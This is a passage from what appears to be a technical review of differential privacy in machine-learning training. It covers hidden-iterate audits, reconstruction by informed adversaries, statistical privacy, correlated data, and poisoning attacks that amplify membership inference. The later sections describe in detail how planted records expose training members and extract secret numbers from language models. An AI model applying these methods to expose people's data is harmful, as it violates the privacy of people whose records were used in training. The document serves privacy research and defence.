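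log(1 − q + q · p₁(v)/p₀(v))

where p₁ and p₀ are the probability densities of v with and without the target in the batch. Annamalai's loss keeps a running total of these logarithms in the higher digits of the parameter and the latest noisy sum in the lower digits.

For example, let σ = 1, q = 0.1 and the parameter be 340.8. Rounding to the nearest ten gives 340, which represents a running total of 0.34, and leaves a noisy sum of 0.8. The new logarithm is about 0.03, which the code represents as 30. The gradients must therefore add 30 to the total and remove the old 0.8, a net change of 29.2. The parameter becomes 370 plus the new noise, plus 1 if the target is in the batch. The noise cannot change the stored total as long as it is well below 10.

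Clipping limits each record's gradient to 1, so no single record could make a change of 29.2. The loss divides the change among all the records in the batch, so each contributes a tiny amount. Annamalai used ten billion records with the value 0 and a target with the value 1. After the last step, the adversary reads the total from the parameter and, if it is high, guesses that the target was present.

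Annamalai ran the training 10,000 times, half of them with the target, and measured the leakage at theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10. The final parameter leaked as much as the whole sequence of iterates at every ε. The experiment did not use confidence intervals, but the construction explains why the values match.

The counterexample rules out any theorem that gives DP-SGD a smaller ε for every loss function just because the earlier iterates are hidden. It also means that an adversary who chooses the loss, as the standard guarantee allows, may not need the earlier iterates. But it does not show that an ordinary network stores its history in this way. Annamalai leaves open whether the usual losses and network designs have some property that prevents it. A better bound for ordinary networks is still possible, but someone would first have to identify such a property and prove that it helps.

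### Gradients chosen in advance

In *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) studied networks closer to ordinary ones. Earlier audits by Nasr and colleagues had reached the standard bound with inserted gradients, but they needed access to the iterates. In the new audits, the adversary chose every inserted gradient before training began and saw only the final parameters. It also knew the starting parameters, the other records and the contents of each batch, so any gain in privacy could come only from hiding the iterates.

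The adversary picks one parameter and inserts a gradient of the maximum length that affects only that parameter. After training, it checks how far the parameter has moved from its starting value. A large network has so many parameters that the ordinary gradients barely affect any one of them, so the adversary can pick one at random. For a small house-price prediction network with only 68 parameters, the adversary first simulated training to find one that would otherwise move very little.

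When the adversary inserted the gradient at every step, the measured leakage matched the standard bound for two image classifiers and came close to it for the small network. The inserted gradients were constant, so the experiment reproduces the linear case inside a real network. Cebere and colleagues conclude that hiding the iterates does not improve the guarantee for a record used in every step.

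They then inserted the gradient at every fifth or every 25th step, and trained proportionally longer to keep the standard ε the same. The measured leakage fell below the bound, and fell further as the insertions became rarer, because the steps in between added noise that the attack could not remove. The standard analysis does not count this noise as protection, because an inserted gradient could in principle influence the ordinary gradients that follow it and so preserve its own effect.

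To see how far such influence could go, Cebere and colleagues also let the adversary design the loss. The target is used only in the first step, where it shifts a single parameter by C. Later gradients have the largest size that clipping allows, and they push in one direction if the parameter is above C/2 and in the other if it is below. The target's small initial shift can therefore affect the direction of every later push.

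The outcome depends on the size of the batch relative to the noise. A batch of B records can produce a total push of BC, while the noise has a standard deviation of σC. The researchers tested batches of 1 to 16 records over 25 steps and found two regimes:

- With large batches relative to the noise, the final parameter leaked as much after 25 steps as after the first one. Hiding the iterates gained nothing.
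- With small batches relative to the noise, the measured leakage fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

By contrast, in the convex case that Feldman and colleagues studied, the privacy loss of a record used once keeps falling towards zero as training continues. The result for small batches is only evidence of better privacy, because a cleverer adversary might recover more. The result for large batches is firmer because the attack reaches the upper bound. Cebere and colleagues point out that Annamalai's construction assumes a large batch, so it doesn't cover small ones.

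Private training usually uses batches of hundreds or thousands of records with a σ in the single digits. At these settings, the worst possible loss function cancels the benefit of hiding the iterates. But in an ordinary network, this would require hundreds of unrelated records to push together in a direction set by one record's earlier contribution. Cebere and colleagues doubt that a real record could have this effect. They find the inserted gradients themselves more plausible, because other researchers have designed networks in which a chosen input affects almost only one parameter throughout training.

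The results also matter for machine unlearning, which tries to remove a record's influence from a model after training. One method continues training without the record, adding noise until it hides the record's influence. If some influence can survive any number of further steps, this method cannot guarantee complete removal from a deep network.

### Bounds beyond convex losses

Some newer theorems cover non-convex losses but need other restrictions. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness*, keep the parameters within a bounded region and require the gradient to have no sudden jumps. The privacy loss then levels off, although later and at a higher value than for a convex loss. The theorem does not conflict with the counterexamples, because their gradients jump. Annamalai's loss rounds the parameter, and the one designed by Cebere and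 colleagues switches direction at a threshold.

The formula for smooth losses shows why the gain is smaller. Without convexity, an update can stretch the distance between two runs by a factor of up to c = 1 + ηM, where M limits how quickly the gradient changes. Noise added later then has to hide a larger gap, and the noise from the k-th of these steps counts only 1/c²ᵏ as much as it would with a convex loss. If c = 1.1, the contributions add up to

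1/1.1² + 1/1.1⁴ + 1/1.1⁶ + … ≈ 4.8

With a non-convex loss, later noise hides an existing gap no better than about five steps would with a convex loss, however long training continues. *An Improved Privacy and Utility Analysis of Differentially Private SGD* (2025) also finds that its bound on the Rényi loss grows with the square of D, the width of the region containing the parameters, for non-convex losses, compared with D for convex ones. Doubling the width could then quadruple the bound for a non-convex loss. Developers rarely confine a deep network's parameters to a small region, and Cebere and colleagues call this requirement unrealistic for large networks.

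*Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives* (2026) analyses a method that adds noise to the loss function before training and adds none during it. Over the range that the theorem covers, the privacy bound improves with further training, as the parameters approach the exact minimum of the noisy loss. This avoids adding up the privacy loss of each step, but it does not lower the ε of a model trained with DP-SGD, because it is a different training method.

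A correct bound for the final iterate may still be of little use in practice. In *High-Dimensional Privacy-Utility Dynamics of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent on Least Squares*, Lin, Kolaczyk and colleagues (2025) note that some bounds require unusually strong curvature, while others contain unknown constants that could make them meaningless for a real dataset. They instead approximate the privacy loss itself for linear regression with a penalty on large parameters, trained in a single pass over the data. Their method covers the release of the final parameters, chosen intermediate iterates, or an average of several iterates, so it could help a developer who wants to publish a few checkpoints. However, it relies on a conjecture, supported by simulations but not proven, that a simpler continuous process has the same distribution as the real training.

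## Knowing every other record

Even an adversary who sees every step of training gets only a noisy sum of many records' gradients. To isolate the target's contribution, the adversary has to subtract those of the other records, which requires knowing those records. An informed adversary knows every training record except the target. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers have long disagreed about whether a privacy guarantee needs to hold against an adversary who does.

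Knowing the other records is different from choosing them. Someone who steals a copy of a hospital's files the day before a new patient arrives knows the other records without having influenced them. The distinction doesn't matter under differential privacy, but privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines explains on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, that it does matter when the adversary knows only part of the data.

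### Reconstructing the one unknown record

Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, ask whether an adversary could recover the target record itself. Their adversary knows the other training records, the final parameters and the training algorithm, and may also have side knowledge, such as similar images from a public collection. They call this adversary unrealistic but study it because a defence that works against it also works against weaker attackers, and because the definition of differential privacy implicitly assumes the same kind of adversary.

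If training is deterministic, an informed adversary can decide between two candidate records by training a model with each and checking which one matches the released model. Recovering a record without candidates is harder, but for some simple models it takes only algebra. Logistic regression has a convex loss, and when training reaches the minimum, the gradients of all the records add up to zero. The adversary can therefore compute the target's gradient as minus the sum of the others.

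Suppose a hospital's model predicts a disease from a patient's age and number of admissions, and has an intercept, a parameter whose input is 1 for every patient. A record's gradient is the model's error on that record multiplied by each input in turn. The error is the predicted probability minus the true label, which is 1 for patients with the disease and 0 for the rest. If training has brought the sum of all patients' gradients to zero, and the other patients' gradients add up to (0.2, 12, 0.6), then the target's gradient is (−0.2, −12, −0.6). The first entry is the error, because the intercept's input is 1. Dividing the gradient by the error gives the inputs (1, 60, 3), which describe a 60-year-old with three admissions. The error is negative, so the patient has the disease, and the model predicted it with a probability of 80%.

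Balle and colleagues prove that this attack works for a broad family of models that includes linear and logistic regression. It works whether or not the model overfits, so the usual precautions against memorisation do not help.

No such formula exists for neural networks, so the researchers trained another network to do the work:

1. The adversary trains thousands of shadow models, each on the known records plus one substitute for the target.
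2. The adversary trains a "reconstructor" network that takes a shadow model's parameters as input and tries to output the substitute image.
3. The adversary gives the reconstructor the parameters of the real model.

They tested the attack on 1,000 target images from each of two datasets. The adversary knew 10,000 other images in the handwritten digit dataset, or 5,000 in the photograph dataset. An attack succeeded if the reconstructed image had a smaller average squared pixel error, measured against the target, than the most similar image the adversary already had.

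| | Error, handwritten digits | Error, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Most similar image the adversary already had | 0.0232 | 0.0291 |
| Standard attack | 0.0089 | 0.0049 |
| Attack using only the model's outputs | 0.0110 | 0.0198 |
| Attack on networks with ReLU, a common activation function | 0.0182 | 0.0324 |
| Attack without knowing the starting parameters | 0.0695 | 0.0931 |

The standard attack worked just as well on photographs when the adversary knew 50,000 others, so a larger dataset did not protect the target. The attack also worked almost as well when the substitutes were photographs of other kinds of objects, so they did not have to resemble the training data closely.

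However, the attack failed when the adversary knew every other record but not the random parameters from which training started. On the digits, it failed even with five million shadow models. Adversaries sometimes know the starting parameters, for instance when a developer fine-tunes a public model or publishes training code with a fixed seed.

Balle and colleagues then trained the digit classifiers with clipped gradients and Gaussian noise, using the full dataset at every step. Their best attack failed even at values of ε far too large to rule out membership inference, and the classifiers lost almost no accuracy. At small values of ε, the reconstructor produced realistic images that looked nothing like the target. Weak guarantees can suffice against reconstruction because the adversary has to find one image among an enormous number of possibilities, rather than choose between two as in membership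 inference. This protection comes from uncertainty about the target, and it holds even if the adversary knows every other record.

### Other people's records as noise

Other researchers think an adversary's uncertainty about the other records should also count as protection. In *Statistical Privacy*, Breutigam and Reischuk (2025) argue that an adversary who knows almost everything is rare in practice, and that guarding against one reduces accuracy too much. Records the adversary does not know hide the target much as added noise would.

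Suppose a database has 10,000 records, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the owner publishes the exact number of ones. An adversary who knows none of the records initially assigns a 50% probability to the target record being 1. If the published count is 5,050, this probability rises to 5,050/10,000, or 50.5%, because each record is equally likely to be among the ones. The other records make the count vary with a standard deviation of about √10,000/2 = 50, while the target changes it by only 1.

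An adversary who knows some of the records can subtract them from the count, so only the records that remain unknown hide the target.

| Other records unknown to the adversary | Standard deviation of their sum | Posterior if the count is one standard deviation above average | ε for which δ is below one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 9,999 | 50 | 50.5% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 5 | About 55% | 1 |
| None | 0 | 100% or 0% | None |

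The last column requires a δ above zero because every record might be a 1, in which case the count would reveal them all. This is extraordinarily unlikely with 100 unknown records.

*Empirical Differential Privacy* (2019) traces this approach, known as noiseless privacy, to work by Duan in 2009 and by Bhaskar and colleagues in 2011. A noiseless method publishes exact answers and relies entirely on the randomness of the data. Statistical privacy is similar but also allows the owner to add noise or to answer from a random sample of the records. Breutigam and Reischuk require that for every record, every two values α and β that it could have, and every set S of answers,

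Pr[answer ∈ S, given that the target is α] ≤ e^ε · Pr[answer ∈ S, given that the target is β] + δ

The inequality looks like the one for differential privacy, but the probabilities include the randomness of the other records as well as any added noise. A record the adversary knows has only one possible value. If the adversary knows every record except the target, the data contributes no randomness, and Breutigam and Reischuk treat this extreme case as differential privacy.

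Between these extremes, a privacy definition must specify whether an adversary with partial knowledge is passive or active. A passive adversary knows some records but has not influenced them, while an active adversary chose them. With an active adversary, the guarantee has to hold for the worst values those records could have. Early definitions of noiseless privacy implicitly assumed an active adversary.

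Whether the adversary is passive or active makes no difference for the coin count, since either one subtracts the known records. It does make a difference for a website that publishes the number of users with a rare disease only when there are at least 20. A passive adversary who knows a few of the users will usually see no number. An active adversary can register 19 fake users with the disease, so that any published number shows that at least one real user has it. According to Desfontaines, researchers used a similar method to defeat a threshold in Facebook's ad-targeting system. A developer who trains on public contributions therefore needs to assume an active adversary.

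### Where the protection can fail

The coin calculation assumed that the owner knows how the data arose. *Empirical Differential Privacy* points out that noiseless methods require records drawn independently from one known distribution, which in practice the owner has to guess. Steinke and Ullman (2020) argue in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* that an approximate model can be good enough for statistics and still fail to protect privacy.

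They imagine measurements from two testing centres, one of which rounds to whole numbers. Treating all the measurements as a smooth bell curve barely affects the average, but the decimals in a published average could show that somebody went to the centre that doesn't round. Outliers are a more obvious problem. If the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees with Covid-19 exceeds a billion dollars, Jeff Bezos is probably one of them. Noise scaled to the differences between typical employees would not hide his presence.

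A privacy analysis can model the data correctly and still make wrong assumptions about the adversary. In another example from Steinke and Ullman, each person has d features and one secret label, each independently +1 or −1. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature and receives the weighted sum of the features' correlations with the label, summed over everyone in the dataset. If the analyst chooses the weights without knowing the data, a typical person has little effect on the answer, so a little noise seems enough to protect privacy.

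An adversary who knows one person's features can use them as the weights. Each of that person's features then shifts the answer toward the secret label, while other people's contributions mostly cancel out. With 100 people and 10,000 features, the target shifts the answer by 10,000, and everyone else makes it vary with a standard deviation of about 1,000. Under the average-case analysis, noise of around 100 would suffice, but that is too little to make a practical difference here. Differential privacy would require noise of around 10,000. The data was random, as the average-case model assumes, but the adversary knew more than the model allows for. Steinke and Ullman note that with genetic data, knowing a relative's features might be enough.

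The adversary may also learn more later. *Algorithms with More Granular Differential Privacy Guarantees* (2022) calls assumptions about an adversary's knowledge very brittle because future releases can invalidate them. If someone leaks 9,899 of the coin records, the adversary moves from the first row of the table to the second, although the published count has not changed. Steinke and Ullman observe that a privacy leak cannot be retracted, unlike a medical study that rests on a false assumption. To rely on an assumption about the adversary's knowledge, a developer who publishes a model's weights would have to predict what every future reader of them might find out.

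Combining releases harms privacy the most. *Why Privacy Needs Composition* (2020), also by Steinke and Ullman, gives the example of an employer who can ask the company's health insurer how many employees have claimed for a certain condition. The count is 416 one day and 417 the next, and one person joined the company in between, so the employer knows that the new employee has the condition. Each count seems harmless on its own if the employer is uncertain about the other employees, but subtracting one count from the other removes the effect of that uncertainty. The same subtraction would work on the coin records, because the unknown records contribute equally to the counts before and after the target joins.

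The two releases can come from different organisations. In 2008 Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith described two hospitals that separately publish anonymised tables covering some of the same patients. Each table leaves several possible diagnoses for each patient. Someone who knows that Alice visited both hospitals can look for a diagnosis that is possible in both tables.

If the insurer adds fresh noise to each answer, the employer might see 420 and then 415, which reveals little. But the employer could repeat the question and average the answers to cancel the noise, so the insurer has to add more noise as the number of questions grows. Differential privacy provides a way to calculate how much more.

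Average-case guarantees can break down entirely when a later question depends on an earlier answer. Steinke and Ullman demonstrate this with two procedures applied to a list of random bits. With 10,000 bits and suitable settings, they work as follows:

- One procedure publishes a noisy copy of the list in which each bit is right with probability 55%.
- The other accepts a guess at the whole list and returns nothing unless more than 52.5% of the guessed bits are right, in which case it returns the entire list.

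The noisy copy reveals little about any one bit, but an adversary can submit it as the guess in the second procedure. The copy is about 55% right, so the procedure almost certainly returns everyone's data. Without the copy, the second procedure would seem safe, because the bits are random and a blind guess gets about 50% of them right, with less than a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding 52.5%.

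Steinke and Ullman also give gradient descent as a natural example of adaptive questioning. The bound for each step of DP-SGD holds regardless of what the adversary has already learned, but an average-case analysis would have to work out how uncertain the adversary still is about the other records after every step.

### The defenders' replies

Supporters of average-case definitions can answer some of these objections. Under statistical privacy, different records may have different distributions, and the data owner can treat any number of records as known to the adversary. An owner who suspects that an adversary knows 90% of the records can calculate the protection that the remaining 10% provide. This makes the assumption explicit, but the owner still has to choose the percentage.

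*Empirical Differential Privacy* tries to avoid guessing the distribution by estimating how much privacy a query has when applied to random data. Breutigam and Reischuk find that randomness in the data substantially improves privacy when the data owner also adds noise. They also find that answering from a random sample compares favourably with adding artificial noise. Their formulas cover a single counting query about independent records that all have the same probability of a positive answer.

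*Parallel Composition for Statistical Privacy* (2026), the newest reply, addresses repeated queries. It divides the records at random into parts and proves limits on the privacy lost over several queries, without needing fresh randomness in the data before each one. If each query uses its own part, no record can influence two answers, so subtracting one answer from another no longer isolates anybody. The answers are less accurate, however, because each uses fewer records. Ten queries about the 10,000 coin records would use 1,000 records each, and the total of the unknown records in each part would have a standard deviation of about 16 instead of 50. Training is harder to protect this way, since it normally uses each record many times.

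The defenders mainly object that worst-case noise ruins the results, but the extent of the damage depends on the task. Suppose a researcher uses the coin records to estimate how common ones are in the wider population. Chance already makes the count vary with a standard deviation of 50. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 5, about what the 100 unknown records provided at ε = 1, raises the total standard deviation only to √(50² + 5²) ≈ 50.2. For one count over a large dataset, protecting against an informed adversary adds almost no error.

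The loss of accuracy is much larger for deep networks, but the existing formulas for statistical privacy do not cover them. Steinke and Ullman recommend making assumptions about the data distribution only when predicting how accurate a private method will be. If those assumptions are wrong, the results are less accurate than expected, but nobody's data leaks.

### Correlated records

Critics have also argued that differential privacy depends on a hidden assumption about the data. In 2011 Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala published a "no free lunch" theorem. As Machanavajjhala (2012) summarised it in the lecture *Privacy of Correlated Data & Relaxations of Differential Privacy*, no method can guarantee both privacy and any usefulness without assumptions about how the data arose and what the adversary knows. Suppose an adversary believes that Ada has a disease exactly when more than half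 of her town has it. Any useful statistic from a survey of the town then reveals Ada's health, whether or not she took part.

Real correlations are weaker but can still matter. Suppose ten relatives live together and always catch the same contagious disease. The owner publishes a noisy count of sick people with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0. If only one record depended on Ada's health, an adversary who was 50% certain that she was sick could become at most 62% certain. But her health determines all ten records, so the odds can change by a factor of up to e⁵ ≈ 148, and the adversary could become 99% certain.

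Liu, Chakraborty and Mittal, in *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, concluded that differential privacy implicitly assumes independent records. Using data from Gowalla, a location-sharing network, they showed that an adversary could use a person's friendships to infer their location from differentially private answers. They proposed "dependent differential privacy", which adds more noise when records are more strongly related.

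Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in the comments below their post that the guarantee does not assume this. Under it, nothing bad will happen to people as a result of contributing their data, however the records are related. In McSherry's terms, differential privacy conceals the data that comes *from* each individual but not the data *about* each individual. If Ada's relatives reveal the family's genes, withholding Ada's record would not keep those genes secret. McSherry called it an ethical question whether Ada has a right to suppress her relatives' contributions.

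Mittal accepted the distinction but maintained that secrets about people are what matter in many real datasets, including social and genetic ones. He wrote that system designers were applying differential privacy without checking whether relationships between records could expose the secrets the designers meant to protect. McSherry is right about the mathematics, and Mittal's warning is still useful to anyone who reads ε as a limit on everything an adversary can learn about a person.

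Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, attribute the disagreement to a confusion between correlation and causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron both join a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's record will tend to differ between cases where Ada's record happens to be positive and cases where it happens to be negative, so the survey's results can differ between these cases by more than ε allows. But if somebody changed only Ada's record, differential privacy would limit the effect on the results to ε, however the records are related.

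The causal reading also distinguishes the effect of Ada's record from the effect of her health. If Ada had been born with the disease, Byron's genes, and therefore his record, could have been different too. Two records would then differ, so the effect on the results could be as large as 2ε. Changing Byron's genes would not change Ada's, so the effect of his health is at most ε.

### An adversary assumed or withstood

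The definition of differential privacy mentions no adversary, though Tschantz and colleagues cite several papers that say it assumes an adversary who knows every record but one. A 2023 UN handbook on private computation more accurately describes differential privacy as a measure of how much an algorithm leaks, so it can withstand attackers with unlimited side knowledge.

The informed adversary appears in those papers because it gives ε a simpler meaning. An adversary who already knows every other record can learn nothing more about Ada from those records, so the results can change the adversary's beliefs about Ada only through her own record, and ε limits the whole change. For an adversary who knows less, ε limits only the part of the change that Ada's record causes.

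As a result, a less informed adversary can sometimes learn more from the same results. In the household of ten, someone who knows the other nine relatives' health already knows Ada's and gains nothing from the noisy count. A stranger who knows none of it might go from 50% to 99% certainty about Ada's health. As Balle and colleagues argue, protection against an informed adversary extends to weaker ones, but this protection limits only the difference that the target record makes, not everything a weaker adversary could learn about the person.

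Anyone who wants the broader limit has to describe how records are correlated, which again means guessing the distribution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the owner knows exactly how strongly records depend on one another, and that it considers only pairs of records. *Privacy-preserving Analysis of Correlated Data* (2016) uses Pufferfish, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's more general framework for stating which secrets to protect and which distributions to consider. The paper identifies a shortage of methods that satisfy Pufferfish's privacy definition as the main difficulty.

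Training data often contains facts about people who did not supply them. If ten colleagues' emails all include Ada's phone number, a privacy guarantee for each email account protects each colleague's contribution, but the model could still learn the number from the ten accounts together. A developer who knows about the copies can remove them or treat them as a single record. Otherwise, Ada's number is protected only by the much weaker guarantee for a group of ten records.

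## Controlling other records

An adversary who knows the other training records can subtract their contribution to a model. An adversary who chooses some of those records can also change how strongly the model reacts to the target. Adding chosen records to the training data to manipulate the model is called poisoning. Most research on poisoning is about attacks that make a model less accurate or give it hidden behaviour, but Tramèr and colleagues used it to expose other people's records. Their adversary adds records once, before training starts, and afterwards only queries the finished model.

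Similar attacks exist in cryptography, where being able to change protected data also helps an adversary read it. An adversary who can't read an encrypted message may still be able to alter it, watch how the recipient's software reacts, and repeat this until they have worked out the content.

### Making the target the tie-breaker

The clearest example is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which simply stores its training records. To label a new image, it finds the k most similar stored images and takes a majority vote among their labels.

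Suppose k = 3 and the adversary wants to know whether a photograph of a cat, labelled "cat", is in the training data. The adversary plants three records: an exact copy labelled "cat", an exact copy labelled "dog", and a very slightly altered copy labelled "dog". After training, the adversary asks the classifier to label the original photograph.

| Is the target in the data? | The three nearest records | Answer |
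|---|---|---|
| Yes | Target ("cat"), exact copy ("cat"), exact copy ("dog") | Cat |
| No | Exact copy ("cat"), exact copy ("dog"), altered copy ("dog") | Dog |

The votes of the two exact copies cancel out, so the third vote decides. That vote comes from the target if it is in the training data and from the altered copy if it is not. The adversary is right every time, as long as no other training image is closer to the photograph than the altered copy. Tramèr and colleagues also show that for some records, an adversary who plants nothing can do no better than guess.

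Planting many correctly labelled copies of the target fails because the model then memorises the photograph whether or not the target record was there. With three planted copies labelled "cat", the classifier outputs "cat" in both cases. To tell the cases apart, the adversary needs the target to have enough influence, meaning that its presence must change the model noticeably. Correct copies reduce that influence, since one more makes little difference.

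### Mislabelled copies in neural networks

In neural networks, a single record can rarely break an exact tie, because training is random and every record has some effect on the result. Tramèr and colleagues therefore relied on outliers being the easiest records to detect. A network usually has a low loss on an outlier only if it trained on it. The adversary can't change the target but can turn it into an outlier by planting copies that all have the same wrong label. The network then learns the wrong label, and only the target itself, if it is in the training data, counters this with the right label.

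One target was a picture of a ship. Without poisoning, networks that had trained on it gave the label "ship" a confidence between 99.99% and 100%, and the other networks gave it between 99.98% and 100%. These ranges are so similar that an attacker could learn almost nothing from the confidence. When 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, confidence fell to between 0.4% and 28.5% for networks that had also trained on the correctly labelled picture, and to between 0% and 2.4% for the rest. Any confidence above 2.4% now showed that the network had trained on the correctly labelled picture.

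In the main experiment, the researchers trained 128 networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and attacked 250 randomly chosen images with LiRA. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack found 7% of members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies of each target. Even a single copy raised the true-positive rate by a factor of 1.75. Finding half of the members meant a false-positive rate of 24% without poisoning, but only 0.05% with poisoning. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, poisoning raised the true-positive rate from 22% to 69% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

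Poisoning helped most against the images that were hardest to detect without it. For the hardest 5%, four poisoned copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1%, no better than guessing, to 43%. For the easiest 5%, the rate was already 73% and hardly changed. People whose data resembles everyone else's are normally at little risk from membership inference, but they lose much of this protection if an adversary can plant a few records aimed at them.

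Poisoning also reduces the computation the attack requires. LiRA requires comparison models because a confidence of 99% can be high for one image and low for another. With 16 mislabelled copies, the confidences for different images fall in a similar range, so the adversary can use one threshold for all of them without training any models. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this attack identified 43% of members, compared with 0.1% without poisoning.

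The adversary needs to know roughly what the target image looks like before training. Using a similar-looking picture in place of the target reduced the true-positive rate by a factor of less than 1.6. The choice of wrong label matters little if all the copies share it. When each copy had a different wrong label, the attack did worse at low false-positive rates than with no poisoning, because the networks spread their confidence over many classes and the target barely affected that confidence.

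A developer might not notice the attack. Poisoning all 250 targets at once took up to 4,000 mislabelled images and lowered test accuracy from 92% to 88%, but an adversary interested in one person would plant only a handful.

### What a privacy guarantee would rule out

None of these networks had formal privacy protection. Differential privacy covers poisoned datasets too, so the limit on error rates shows which of these results it would have prevented. If δ is negligible, the true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate. Finding 59% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1% therefore requires

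e^ε ≥ 0.59 / 0.001 = 590, or ε ≥ ln 590 ≈ 6.4

An attack can find 50% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.05% only if the model's ε is at least 6.9.

At ε = 8, this simple limit no longer rules out the attack, but the full privacy curve still may. For the image classifier with μ = 1.57 that Gomez and colleagues analysed, the curve limits the true-positive rate to about 6% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. That is slightly less than the 7% that LiRA reached on unprotected networks without poisoning.

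Tramèr and colleagues expected differentially private training to stop their attack, but tested a less demanding defence called loss clipping, which limits the loss of each record instead of its gradient. With a limit of 1, one mislabelled copy still helped the adversary, but additional copies made the attack weaker at low false-positive rates, because the target's loss could no longer grow large enough to counteract them. Clipping at this limit barely weakened LiRA without poisoning. A limit of 0.001 reduced the networks' accuracy from 91% to 87%. LiRA alone then did little better than chance, but poisoning made it up to three times as successful.

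Chen, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning*, did test DP-SGD. Their adversary wants to expose all the members of one class, such as every aeroplane in the training data, and does not know the individual images. It has other images from the same source and uses them in one of two ways:

- In the dirty-label attack, it plants pictures of aeroplanes with wrong labels.
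- In the clean-label attack, it plants correctly labelled pictures of other things, with tiny changes that make the network's early layers respond as if to an aeroplane. The pictures look normal to a human checker, but the adversary has to know which public network the developer is building on.

The table shows results for one type of network, ResNet50, trained on 10,000 clean CIFAR-10 images, with 1,000 planted images in the poisoned cases. The first three columns give the attack's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

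| Training method | No poisoning | Dirty-label | Clean-label | Test accuracy with clean-label poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.597 | 0.930 | 0.861 | 84% |
| Stopping early | 0.561 | 0.566 | 0.569 | 85% |
| Penalty on large parameters | 0.519 | 0.521 | 0.527 | 80% |
| DP-SGD, ε ≈ 3.1 | 0.518 | 0.533 | 0.531 | 74% |

DP-SGD made both attacks little better than guessing. Two ordinary precautions against overfitting were also effective and reduced the model's accuracy less, but they provide no guarantee, and the adversary did not adapt the poisoned records to them.

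The clean-label attack is less worrying than its AUC suggests. Under ordinary training, it raised the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate only from 1.1% to 1.7%, compared with 7.4% for the dirty-label attack. It also had almost no effect when the developer trained the whole network instead of just the last layers. Chen and colleagues measured these effects with a simple membership test, and they report that poisoning also improved a stronger one.

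### Joint training with a dishonest partner

Sometimes an adversary legitimately supplies a large part of the training data. For example, two hospitals might want to train a model on their combined patient records without showing each other any files. Secure multi-party computation, a set of cryptographic methods, lets them do this. The hospitals exchange encrypted or scrambled numbers and end up with the trained model, and neither learns more about the other's records than the model reveals.

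Tramèr and colleagues simulated a dishonest partner in such a project. Each party contributed 12,500 images from CIFAR-10, and the dishonest one gave all its images the same label. This turned the honest party's images in every other class into outliers. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 16% of the honest party's images, up from 9%. The false-positive rate needed to identify half of them fell from 24% to 3%. Loss clipping with a limit of 1 did not weaken this attack.

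The dishonest partner follows every step of the protocol and cheats only in its choice of data. The protocol still works as designed, but it does not protect what the model reveals, and the partner's data makes the model reveal more. The protocol also makes this cheating harder to catch, because the honest hospital cannot see that its partner's records all have the same label.

Secure computation hides the data during training, and differential privacy limits what the result reveals, so the hospitals need both. They can run DP-SGD inside the protocol if they generate the noise together and neither of them knows it. Fu and Wang found that some published systems get this noise wrong.

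### Recovering values the adversary does not know

Poisoning can also help an adversary fill in information missing from a record. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their adversary knew everything about a target except the person's gender, and added copies of the target's record to the training data with each gender and the wrong income. The networks then had a high loss on both versions of the record when given the correct income, and training on the real record noticeably lowered the loss on the version with the correct gender. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 30% of the women, compared with 1% without poisoning.

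Without poisoning, the attack did worse than a guess based only on general patterns in the population, so the networks seemed to leak nothing about the targeted individuals. With four or more planted records per target, the attack did better than that guess.

In another experiment, they hid random six-digit numbers in the training text of small language models. An adversary who knew but could not influence the text before a number planted 64 copies of that text followed by something else. This reduced the guesswork needed to find the number by a factor of about 3.5. If the adversary could also choose the text before the number, the median number of guesses fell from 9,018 to 230. An adversary could choose that text by, for example, designing the form that people fill in.

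*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) develops this idea further. Its adversary knows that the training data contains a sentence with a certain person's social security number, but does not know the number. The adversary plants about 100 versions of the sentence with random numbers and makes the training process raise the model's loss on them. Training on the real record lowers the loss on the true number, so the model ends up with a low loss on that number and a high loss on similar ones. As a result, it tends to produce the true number when someone asks it to complete the sentence.

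An adversary who can change the loss function, or who controls their own training in federated learning, can easily raise the loss on the planted records. An adversary who can only supply data has to add carefully chosen text to each planted record so that ordinary training has a similar effect. To find that text, the adversary needs a model with the same architecture as the target model. The table shows how many of 100 secret numbers each adversary made a model produce with probability above 50%.

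| Adversary | GPT-2 Small | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 0 | 0 |
| Supplies data only | 57 | 100 |
| One of ten participants in federated learning | 93 | 83 |
| Changes the loss function | 100 | 100 |

The researchers invented the secrets, and in the centralised experiments the models were trained on the data 20 times, which encourages memorisation. In a test of the data-only attack on one secret, 100 planted records worked better than 50, but 500 or 1,000 weakened the attack. In federated learning, the organiser may be able to spot the malicious participant. Of four published defences, two failed to remove the participant, one succeeded but also rejected honest participants, and one made no mistakes.

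### A claimed bypass of differential privacy

Al Mamun and colleagues also trained GPT-2 Small with DP-SGD, using one secret number and the adversary who can change the loss function. The model never produced the secret. They then tried a second attack, which takes a list of candidate numbers, alters the digits of each and measures how much the loss rises. A memorised number should show the largest relative rise. The measurements do not support the abstract's description of this attack as "bypassing even differential privacy defenses".

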